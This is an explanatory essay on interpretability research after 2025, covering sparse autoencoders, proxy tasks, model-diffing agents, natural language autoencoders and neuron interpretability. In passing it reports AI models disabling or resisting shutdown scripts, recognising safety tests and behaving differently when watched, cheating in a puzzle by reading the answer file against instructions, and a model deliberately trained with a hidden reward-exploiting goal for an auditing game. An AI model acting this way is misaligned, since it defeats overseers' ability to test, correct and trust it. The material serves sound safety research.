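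Peer review might not have caught all of this. Lee reports that submissions to ICLR rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026, and that a detection company flagged 21% of the 2026 reviews as entirely AI-generated. Still, at least one of several reviewers would likely have noticed the "TODO" notes.

Forum posts are also harder to cite. The ICML record for the probing study gives a volume, page numbers and a fixed text. The March post appears on both the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and its authors can edit it at any time. Kantamneni and Engels kept the text of their first post but replaced its title and added the note at the top. This was honest towards new readers, but earlier citations under the old title now lead to a page whose opening note contradicts the post's conclusion. Researchers still cite forum posts, as Sun and colleagues did with the snippet on frequent latents.

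A commenter on the March post described earlier results that had been published mainly on a forum. During the MATS programme in 2023, the commenter and others compared several ways of finding a concept's direction in a model's activations. Linear probes were excellent classifiers, but they mostly learned spurious correlations, and their directions were useless for steering. Subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other worked well for both classification and steering. The group wrote this up on LessWrong, but in the formal literature it appeared only as one figure in a paper on representation engineering. In hindsight, the commenter thought it should perhaps have been its own paper.

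Two years after that comparison, *AxBench* found a similar pattern, in which the difference in means matched the linear probe at detection and did much better at steering. If the 2023 result had been better known, SAE researchers might have started using this simple baseline earlier. The commenter's group had left SAEs out of the comparison because other researchers were only just beginning to apply them to language models.

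The March post was much less likely to be overlooked, because it came from a well-known team and announced a decision that many people cared about. Less prominent researchers take a larger risk when they publish only on a forum. The team was still posting on the forum in June 2026.

### Did Google's publication rules play a part?

About a week after the March post, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's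 *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The company also held back work that made Google's own models look weaker, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

Complaints continued in November 2026, when *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration at DeepMind's London labs over legally binding restrictions on what employees can say.

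There is no known link between any of this and the SAE posts, and several facts make one unlikely. The team had already used the same format in April 2024, following Anthropic's example. Two of its members co-wrote the negative probing paper, which came out only a month before the March post. The post was openly unflattering about the SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained and released. A company that vets papers may well vet its researchers' forum posts too, in which case choosing a forum would not have avoided the rules. Stricter vetting could still have made papers seem like more trouble, and so made a quick post more attractive, but there is no evidence that it did here.

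## What did the team do after March 2025, and who disagreed?

In March 2025 the team had named a few areas it wanted to explore instead of SAEs. At the start of December, Nanda and seven colleagues announced a larger change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had given up on fully reverse-engineering language models, which means working out everything a model computes and how. They would instead choose problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and use whatever methods solved them. Six of the eight had co-written the March post, and Joshua Engels, one of the other two, had co-written the probing study on 113 datasets.

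The team had been disappointed by progress towards a complete understanding of models. Models had also become more interesting to study, because some now recognised tests, cheated at tasks or resisted being shut down. Most interpretability methods worked poorly on such behaviour in large models that reason at length. The team thought AGI might arrive within two to five years, and wanted their work to be useful within about ten.

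### North Stars and proxy tasks

Under the new approach, a focused project starts with a "North Star", a goal that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI. One example is stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Those models don't exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task they can measure now, such as suppressing the same behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince them that they were closer to the North Star.

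A proxy task is nearly the same idea as the downstream task in the March post. The team added the North Star because a downstream task can lead to true insights that don't matter much, and chose the word "proxy" as a reminder that the task is not the real goal.

Researchers can also start from curiosity and look for a proxy task later. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, two researchers supervised by the team, compared a base model with a version trained to reason step by step. The two models differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", in which the reasoning model goes back on an earlier step. The base model could continue sensibly after "Wait" but was bad at knowing when to reconsider. To test this, the researchers had the base model write the answers, used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with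 a steering vector. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Projects like this can go on for months without producing anything, so the team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks. Researchers who haven't found a proxy task by then can extend the time once, again with a limit, and should otherwise move on.

The last rule is to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. The team had followed it when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down during a set of maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation.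 Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with the clearer prompt.

### Why the team called its SAE work a tactical error

The team used its own SAE research as an example of what goes wrong without proxy tasks. It had spent much of 2024 on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and now thought it had made "significant tactical errors". It had hoped SAEs would provide an interpretable version of any activation, but six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether this was possible.

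The team had shown that SAEs still worked on the largest models and had reduced the reconstruction error, but they couldn't tell what the reduction meant. If a new design raised the loss recovered from 95% to 97%, for example, nobody knew what else researchers could now do. The team had learned more from the harmful-intent experiment and other groups' tests, and still valued SAEs mainly for discovery. They noted one partial exception to the poor results on known concepts, a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though not on English-only data.

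The criticism of reconstruction as a measure is convincing, but it is less clear how much time proxy tasks would have saved. The team already had one in April 2024, when Conmy and Nanda steered GPT-2 XL, and the mixed result did not settle whether SAEs were worth pursuing. In the later steering benchmark, scores for the same SAEs changed a lot depending on how researchers picked the latents, so an early test could have given the team a clear but wrong answer.

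### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The post's main example comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests, which the company ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for recognizing tests and subtracted it from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Nanda and colleagues found this telling, because in 2024 they would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

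The 8% could be partly a side effect of steering. If the prompt about tests also sounds more cautious than the other prompt, subtracting the difference would remove some of the model's caution along with its suspicion, and some of the misbehaviour would come from that. Nanda and colleagues raised a similar possibility but did not think it explained the result. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described related evidence that a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed its written reasoning about being tested.

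The example is better evidence for simple methods than for starting from a proxy task, since Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Several vectors stopped it from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail, so the researchers had to experiment further to understand the results. Lindsey uses objective tasks as a final check, but doesn't find them very helpful during the research and is wary of focusing on them too much. Nanda and colleagues reported this disagreement themselves. They thought Lindsey's team could take a looser approach because it had early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to explore.

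### Gemma Scope 2

Less than three weeks after publishing this criticism of its SAE research, the team released the largest set of SAEs it had made. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release covers every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, with a base and a chat version in each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders for every layer and crosscoders that span four layers.

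Despite the March decision, the team hoped the release would be useful to other researchers. This fits the pragmatic post, in which the team was still excited about SAE research that served a suitable larger goal, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming, but no longer counted lower reconstruction error as a goal in itself. The new SAEs use a version of the Matryoshka method, which the team had praised in March.

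### The June 2026 posts

In June 2026 the team, now called the Language Model Interpretability team, published five informal research updates within about a week. The experiments in the first four don't use SAEs, and the fifth is about a training method.

The first, Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*, complicates the lesson of Sonnet 4.5. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Gemini on three public sets of scenarios designed to elicit unethical behavior, and used a language model to judge whether Gemini's reasoning showed that it thought the scenario was fake. Gemini behaved better when it suspected a trap or a safety test, but worse than its own average when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences.

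In one scenario, Gemini has 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and after each wrong guess it is told whether the number is higher or lower. About ten guesses would be enough if the answers were reliable, but 30% of them are false, so Gemini can fail. It can also open the file that contains the number. Gemini frequently did this or found another way around the puzzle, even when the prompt told it not to cheat and said that it was fine to give up.

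Rajamanoharan and Nanda thought it plausible that the puzzle interpretation caused the cheating, but had no direct evidence that it did. If it did, a test can overstate a model's misbehaviour in real use as well as understate it. Steering is also less informative for a model like Gemini. When steering makes a model misbehave, as with Sonnet 4.5, the result is worth reporting even if side effects are possible, but if steering made Gemini behave better, that would be only weak evidence that the model was safe.

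The second post, Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, describes a simple AI agent the team built to look for differences in behaviour between two models. The agent has up to ten turns to send prompts to both models and compare their answers, and must start by assuming that they are identical. It found, for example, that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne", whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names.

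The researchers tested the agent on cases where they knew the answer. It rarely reported differences between two copies of the same model. When they gave one copy a hidden rule, such as replying in French to prompts under 30 words, the agent often worked out all or part of the rule. It was better at finding what the model did differently than when it did so. For subtle changes, such as answers that were 10% longer, it nearly always did better than an agent that could see only one model.

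The agent failed on a model that other researchers had trained to believe that its user was female. It reported shorter answers, less formatting and other real differences, but never the belief. Google DeepMind blamed the model, because the training had changed more about it than intended. That is a reasonable explanation, but someone using the agent to look for a hidden belief would still not have found one.

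This work bears on SAEs because comparing models is a discovery task, and the team still thought SAEs were useful for discovery. In February 2026, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, compared SAE-based methods with language models that describe the differences in words, and found the simpler methods competitive. Nanda and Conmy were co-authors.

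The next two posts are about where Gemini's safety behaviour comes from. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team gave pretrained Gemini models only supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains a model on example conversations. On a range of safety tests, these models behaved much like the finished ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and other stages. The team did not claim this was true of other companies' models. A commenter suggested that Google might just be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety. Another asked how much of the effect came from pretraining alone, which the comparison does not show.

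In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda found that deleting bad examples from the finetuning data is often a poor way to improve a model's behaviour. One trait they studied was Gemini's tendency to doubt that the year was really 2026. They finetuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the trait carried over. For 734 of the prompts, one of the answers they compared mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with answers from other models largely removed the trait, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The model seems to have learned the trait from the remaining answers, though the researchers did not know which ones or how.

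The fifth post, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, instead tested adding good traits by training Gemini 3 Flash on artificial documents before finetuning it on conversations.

A month later, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team had moved most of its effort away from SAEs after "primarily negative results" on downstream tasks. Other researchers at the company were already using the agents that compare models. Shah and Farquhar also believed that the team's shift had significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere, but they gave no figures.

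### Leo Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published on 5 December 2025, within a week of the pragmatic post. Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a little information and may mislead. Full understanding is more like using a proper debugger, which quickly exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Gao argued that it would help researchers distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. It would also be more likely to apply to future AI systems that look very different from current ones. Gao added that people who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

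Gao also disputed that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can write explanations of a model's features, predict the activations from the explanations alone, put the predictions into the model and measure how much worse it performs. This is much stricter than the loss-recovered measure used for SAEs, which keeps the latents' real values and so doesn't test whether anyone understands them. Gao wrote that every existing method scores exactly zero by the strictest measures, which leaves plenty of room for measurable progress.

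As evidence of progress, Gao compared circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. A circuit that researchers published in 2022 for one simple behaviour had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team could now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that his team had trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 researchers had studied an existing one, but he guessed that his team could extend the method to existing models.

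A commenter doubted that complete reverse-engineering was achievable, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter argued that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, but still wanted ambitious research to continue alongside other work. Nanda and colleagues held a similar position. They called complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, and wanted researchers to judge it by its results on tasks. On whether they were just giving up, they answered, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". They expected the first dangerous systems to resemble current language models if AGI came soon, and pointed out that much existing interpretability research doesn't carry over to new models either.

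### Newton, Darwin and incremental progress

In the most debated reply to the pragmatic post, a commenter argued that its way of choosing projects would lead people away from important discoveries. The commenter wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and that considering only plans that might work within ten years would have made matters worse.

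The team had expected this objection and thought it might be true. Its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research to do. They agreed that part of the field should do it, but suspected that researchers already did too much because they enjoy it. They also described the two-week limit as a point for consciously deciding whether to continue, which a researcher with new ideas could do.

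The commenter also said that much of AI safety seemed to have given up on solving the main problem, though he later said he had not mainly meant Nanda's team. Rohin Shah, who leads the wider safety team at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that many people believe such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI. He also modeled the chance of success with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which small improvements matter most in the middle. An improvement that raises the chance from 50% to 55% would raise a chance of 0.67% only to 0.82%. The commenter put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, so Shah found it odd that he expected so little from incremental work.

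The commenter replied that such work can also do harm, and that he preferred research whose benefits don't depend on luck. He worried that a project to stop models from behaving differently in tests might become a way to produce evidence for persuading politicians and company leaders. They did not settle the matter, but both edited their first comments to make the disagreement clearer.

Criticism also came from a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, who thanked Nanda because "Most people pivot quietly". The sceptic thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and blamed the field for following a few admired people.

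### Can proxy tasks mislead?

The team accepted that people can improve the score on a proxy task, as on any other measure, without getting closer to the goal. Its example was a lie detector that only detects thoughts like "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways that progress on the task could fail to bring progress toward the North Star, and to change the task when that happens.

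One commenter thought that problems in current models were often poor proxies for those in future models. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret by forcing a model to begin its answer with "My secret plan is", but this may stop working as models learn to expect it. The commenter preferred to test methods on models built to have the expected future abilities, such as awareness of this trick. One of the pragmatic post's authors replied that this is reasonable for testing a narrow prediction, but that a problem in a real model is a better proxy when one exists, as with Sonnet 4.5.

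A reader of Gao's post raised a more basic objection, that even a good proxy may not lead to a lasting solution. Companies will want to use any warning signal to improve their models, which rewards models that don't trigger it. Suppose a lie detector catches nine out of ten deceptive versions of a model. A company that keeps retraining until the detector stops flagging the model will end up with either an honest version or a deceptive one that the detector misses. The reader thought a deeper understanding would help developers correct the cause and might be harder to evade.

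Shah and Farquhar described a plan in which the company, for now, relies heavily on reading models' written reasoning, and the interpretability team adds probes against misuse and investigations of suspicious behaviour. The reasoning may not stay readable, so a key aim of the team is to prepare for models that do more of their thinking internally. Some members have therefore returned to the old problem of reading activations, with other tools. By November 2026, Nanda had helped introduce WorkspaceBench, a set of 3,356 questions that test how well a tool can put a model's intermediate steps into words.

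## What do interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders for now?

Researchers now use SAEs mainly to find things they did not know to look for, such as an unexpected pattern in a collection of texts or the cause of a model's bad behaviour. When they already know what they want to detect, they more often use probes. They also have new alternatives to SAEs for discovery, including language models that describe activations in words and renewed attempts to interpret neurons directly.

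### Looking for unknown concepts

The best-known argument for this use was a reply to the negative results by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They pointed out that the tasks on which SAEs had been outperformed all start with an already named concept, such as mentions of dogs or sycophancy, while in the successful uses researchers are looking for the concept. The paper, which ICML published in 2026, cites Google DeepMind's announcement as an example of the pessimism it responds to.

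Its main example is a 2025 project by Movva, Peng and others on generating hypotheses about text. One of their datasets pairs news headlines with reader engagement figures. They represented each headline as a single list of numbers and trained an SAE on these lists. They then picked the latents that best predicted engagement and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis that headlines with that concept get more engagement. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

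An unreliable latent does less harm when a researcher is looking for hypotheses than it does in a classifier. Suppose 100 headlines in a dataset are about protests and the protest latent fires on only 60 of them. A classifier that relies on the latent misses the other 40. The researcher only needs the latent to fire often enough to suggest that protest headlines do well. A language model can then label all 100, and the researcher can test the idea without the SAE. This protects against false discoveries, but the SAE still won't suggest hypotheses about concepts it has no latent for.

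A researcher who tests thousands of latents will also find some that predict engagement by chance. If 10,000 latents had no relation to engagement, about 500 would still appear significant at the usual 5% threshold. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), a framework for analysing text in the social sciences, therefore uses statistical methods designed for testing many hypotheses at once. Its SAE is trained on a separate body of text, so the list of concepts is fixed before researchers look at the data they want to explain.

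Peng and colleagues also described uses outside the social sciences. Researchers used SAEs on data from human raters, whose choices train chat models, and found that the raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that stressed environmental sustainability. Others trained SAEs on protein models and found latents that predict whether a protein stays stable when heated. In December 2025, Nick Jiang and colleagues published a toolkit that uses SAEs to analyse datasets, for example to find how two models' outputs differ. The co-authors included Neel Nanda and Lewis Smith, who had helped announce the move away from SAE research but were still using SAEs for discovery.

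Even this advantage is uncertain. Two months after the toolkit, Nanda also co-wrote the study in which language models that simply described the differences between two models were competitive with SAE-based methods. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that the most important problems may involve known concepts after all, though they did not rule out that SAEs would become useful for those.

Some researchers still use SAEs for known concepts because a person can inspect the result. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) uses them to detect AI-written text. An ordinary classifier might be more accurate, but a teacher who accuses a student of using AI would have a better case if the detector's reasons were readable.

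### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

An SAE breaks down an activation but doesn't show how the model computed it. Transcoders, a variant of SAEs, show more of that computation. Each layer of a language model has a component called an MLP, which contains the layer's neurons. It takes an activation **x** as input and adds an output **y** to the residual stream. An SAE trained on **x** learns to reconstruct **x**, whereas a transcoder learns to predict **y** from **x**, so it can replace the MLP. The transcoder makes this prediction with a large set of latents, only a few of which are active at a time.

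Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders, from March 2025, let a latent that reads from one layer write to that layer and every later one. If **f**⁽ᵏ⁾ is the list of latents that read from layer *k*, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{(\ell)}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,\mathbf{f}^{(k)}$$

A single latent can represent a concept that matters in ten successive layers, instead of ten near-copies, which makes the model's steps much easier to follow.

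Researchers use these latents to draw an attribution graph for one prompt. Each active latent is a point, and each arrow shows how much one latent contributed to another. The contribution is the first latent's value times the strength of the connection. For example, if a latent for "rhymes with 'it'" has a value of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a latent for "rabbit", it contributes 3. If everything else contributes 1, that latent supplies three-quarters of the input to "rabbit". Researchers keep the strongest arrows, treat the graph as a hypothesis about how the model processed the prompt, and test it by changing the latents.

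Peng and colleagues described two findings from Anthropic's use of the method. In the first, researchers gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. A latent for "rabbit" was active at the end of that line, before the model wrote the next one, so the model seemed to plan its rhyme. In the second, the model added 36 and 59. One latent represented the final digit 5 and another represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50, and together they gave 95. It would be hard to guess either mechanism in advance and train a probe for it.

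According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25*, a summary of research from July 2025, researchers replicated attribution graphs on several models but could explain only a minority of prompts. The published examples may therefore be unusually clear.

OpenAI used a related method to investigate a model that sometimes behaved badly. Its researchers collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. They estimated how much each SAE latent contributed to each answer and kept the 100 latents whose contributions differed most between the acceptable and misaligned answers. Many of these pointed towards words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker". The researchers then tested separately whether the latents caused the behaviour. They needed to know which answers were bad, but not what inside the model made them bad.

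### One list of latents for a whole reply

Anthropic's researchers use SAEs in much the same way. They find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, look for the latents that matter in it, and then use them as probes on other transcripts or to build attribution graphs. In its June 2026 update, Anthropic said this is difficult because even a short transcript has thousands of active latents, and many of them track punctuation, syntax or particular words.

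Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried a simple remedy, the turn-averaged SAE. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained the SAE on the averages. For a reply of 500 tokens and an L0 of 50, this leaves 50 activations to read instead of the 25,000 from an ordinary SAE.

Averaging also preserves themes that last through a reply but tends to lose details. A direction with a strength of 10 on only one of 500 tokens has a strength of 0.02 in the average, while a direction with a strength of 1 on every token still has a strength of 1.

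In the researchers' example, an assistant claims that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. (The right answer is 88.) The strongest latents in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an investigator would want to know.

The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare them. When Claude used the latents to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one. But when asked which set of latents described a turn more completely, it chose the turn-averaged set 77% of the time. Turn-averaged SAEs suit questions about a model's general conduct, but they would probably miss one suspicious sentence in a long reply, for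 the same reason that a probe with averaged scores misses a short attack in a long prompt.

Anthropic was also still working on how to pick latents for steering. Its May 2026 update includes a study of how a latent's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will change the model's behaviour.

### A model with a hidden goal

Discovery is hard to score because researchers seldom know what there was to find. Anthropic addressed this problem by hiding something in a model and challenging others to find it, which it calls an auditing game. It published the game in the same month as Google DeepMind's negative results.

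*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Companies often train chat models with a reward model, which scores answers, and training favours the high-scoring ones. Anthropic made up a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, of 52 biases that all reward models share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others dangerous, such as a bias against advice to see a doctor. The researchers trained Claude on documents about the study, then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases while hiding this. To win, a player has to discover that the model's odd habits all come from what it learned about reward models' biases.

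In the first game, four teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden goal, by methods that included using SAEs, provoking the model into revealing answers and analysing its training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or its training data, and failed. Since the three successful teams had both kinds of access, the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

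Anthropic later replaced the human players with AI agents, which let it vary the tools. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that SAEs might therefore be a complicated way of searching the training data by meaning. Sam Marks had raised the same doubt in March 2025, when he counted the success of plain search as evidence against interpretability in general. An investigator who can find the cause by searching the training documents doesn't need an SAE, and one who doesn't have those documents may be unable to train an SAE that helps.

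### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), on this game. Anthropic announced the NLA in May 2026. Subhash Kantamneni, first author of the negative study of SAE probes on 113 datasets, is one of the NLA's three lead authors.

An NLA has the same aim as an SAE, to squeeze an activation through something readable and rebuild it on the other side. In an SAE the readable part is a short list of active latents. In an NLA it is a passage of ordinary text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If **h** is the activation, *z* the description and AR the reconstructor, training lowers the average of

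$$\lVert \mathbf{h}-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

The researchers trained the reconstructor directly on this error. They couldn't train the verbaliser that way because a small change in its weights does not produce a small change in a chosen word, so they used reinforcement learning and rewarded it for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions.

Nothing in this objective requires the text to make sense to people, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on Claude-written summaries of real text, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. The descriptions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after this first stage, and 60% to 80% after reinforcement learning.

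The advantage of NLAs over SAEs is that a description can combine ideas in ways that no fixed dictionary contains, and nobody has to work out afterwards what a latent means. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the same line about the carrot, an NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrot to cheese in the description, then turned the change into a steering vector. Steering made the model write "mouse" or "house" instead of rhyming with "rabbit", but only about half the time.

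Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit models before release. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the NLAs' descriptions suggested that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions showed it fixating on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

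For the auditing game, the researchers trained both the NLA and an SAE on general text, without the invented documents. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could always talk to the suspect model. In some runs it could also search the training data:

| Training data the agent could search | Without NLAs or SAEs | With SAEs | With NLAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Won less than 3% of the time | No reliable gain | Won 12% to 15% of the time |
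| Pretraining data, including the invented documents | Did well | No reliable gain | No gain |
| All of it | Did worse than with the pretraining data alone | No reliable gain | Won more often |

Plain search did very well when the agent had only the pretraining data. The agent typically searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. It did worse when it also had the rest of the data, because it assumed that the problem had arisen later in training and looked there first. The SAE had latents for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

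The comparison favoured the NLA because its verbaliser started as a copy of the suspect model, which had already learned about the invented study. The SAE had to extract that knowledge from activations on unrelated text. This advantage is legitimate in an audit, since a company always has a copy of its own model, but it leaves unclear whether the descriptions came from the activations or from what the verbaliser had already learned. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raised this question about activation verbalisation methods in general in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Either source is good enough for finding a hidden goal, but finding out what a model was thinking at a certain moment requires descriptions that come from the activations.

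The NLA still failed about six times in seven without training data, and its descriptions can be wrong. One description of a text about Korean records named a specific historical chronicle that the text didn't mention. The researchers found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, but they could check only claims about the text, not claims about the model's thoughts. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. After someone else reported an experiment with NLAs on LessWrong, one commenter judged the openly released versions not very useful yet.

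Besides NLAs, other methods compete with SAEs. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes models trained to answer specific questions about an activation, which achieved the best results to date on three of four auditing tasks. The company's October 2026 update improves the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts in an activation using a single table for each layer. The table is estimated from how small changes in activations affect the model's later computation. The improved lens was better at showing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, and it needs neither an SAE nor a second language model to write descriptions.

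### Could researchers read the neurons after all?

Researchers had turned to SAEs because they believed single neurons were too hard to interpret. In November 2026, two publications from Goodfire, Tom McGrath's company, challenged that belief. Nick Cammarata argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence, and that most neurons in modern language models can be understood as they are.

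Cammarata was now arguing against a view he had helped create. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image model, in which a car detector seemed to feed into several unrelated dog neurons. It became a standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now thinks the model was not storing the car in those neurons, because no later part of the network reads it back out. He blames flaws in InceptionV1's architecture for the unreadable neurons in its last layer. When he retrained the model with ordinary improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

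A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls these its two poles. For language models, the essay estimates from Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many jobs that seem unrelated have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

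The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, with McGrath and Cammarata as co-authors), has more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer open model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so on any token the model relies mostly on a small minority of its neurons. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others.

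They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Using only the description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values a model estimated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

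The 95% figure is weaker than it sounds, because random text is an easy contrast. Someone who knows only that a neuron is about Colorado could pass the test, even if the neuron fires on just a few of the sentences that mention Colorado. Replacing activations with guesses is a better test, and resembles the one Leo Gao proposed for ambitious interpretability. But Gao wanted to know how well a model runs when explanations replace many of its features at once. Restoring one neuron at a time doesn't show this, since small errors in thousands of neurons could add up.

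Researchers outside Goodfire reacted within days. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but asked what texts the results came from. A theory of a model's neurons is most valuable when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so they suggested trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. They also proposed comparing explanations with a simple baseline, which is how well someone can predict the model's behaviour just by reading the prompt.

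Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a view similar to Goodfire's by a different route. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases its output just adds "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

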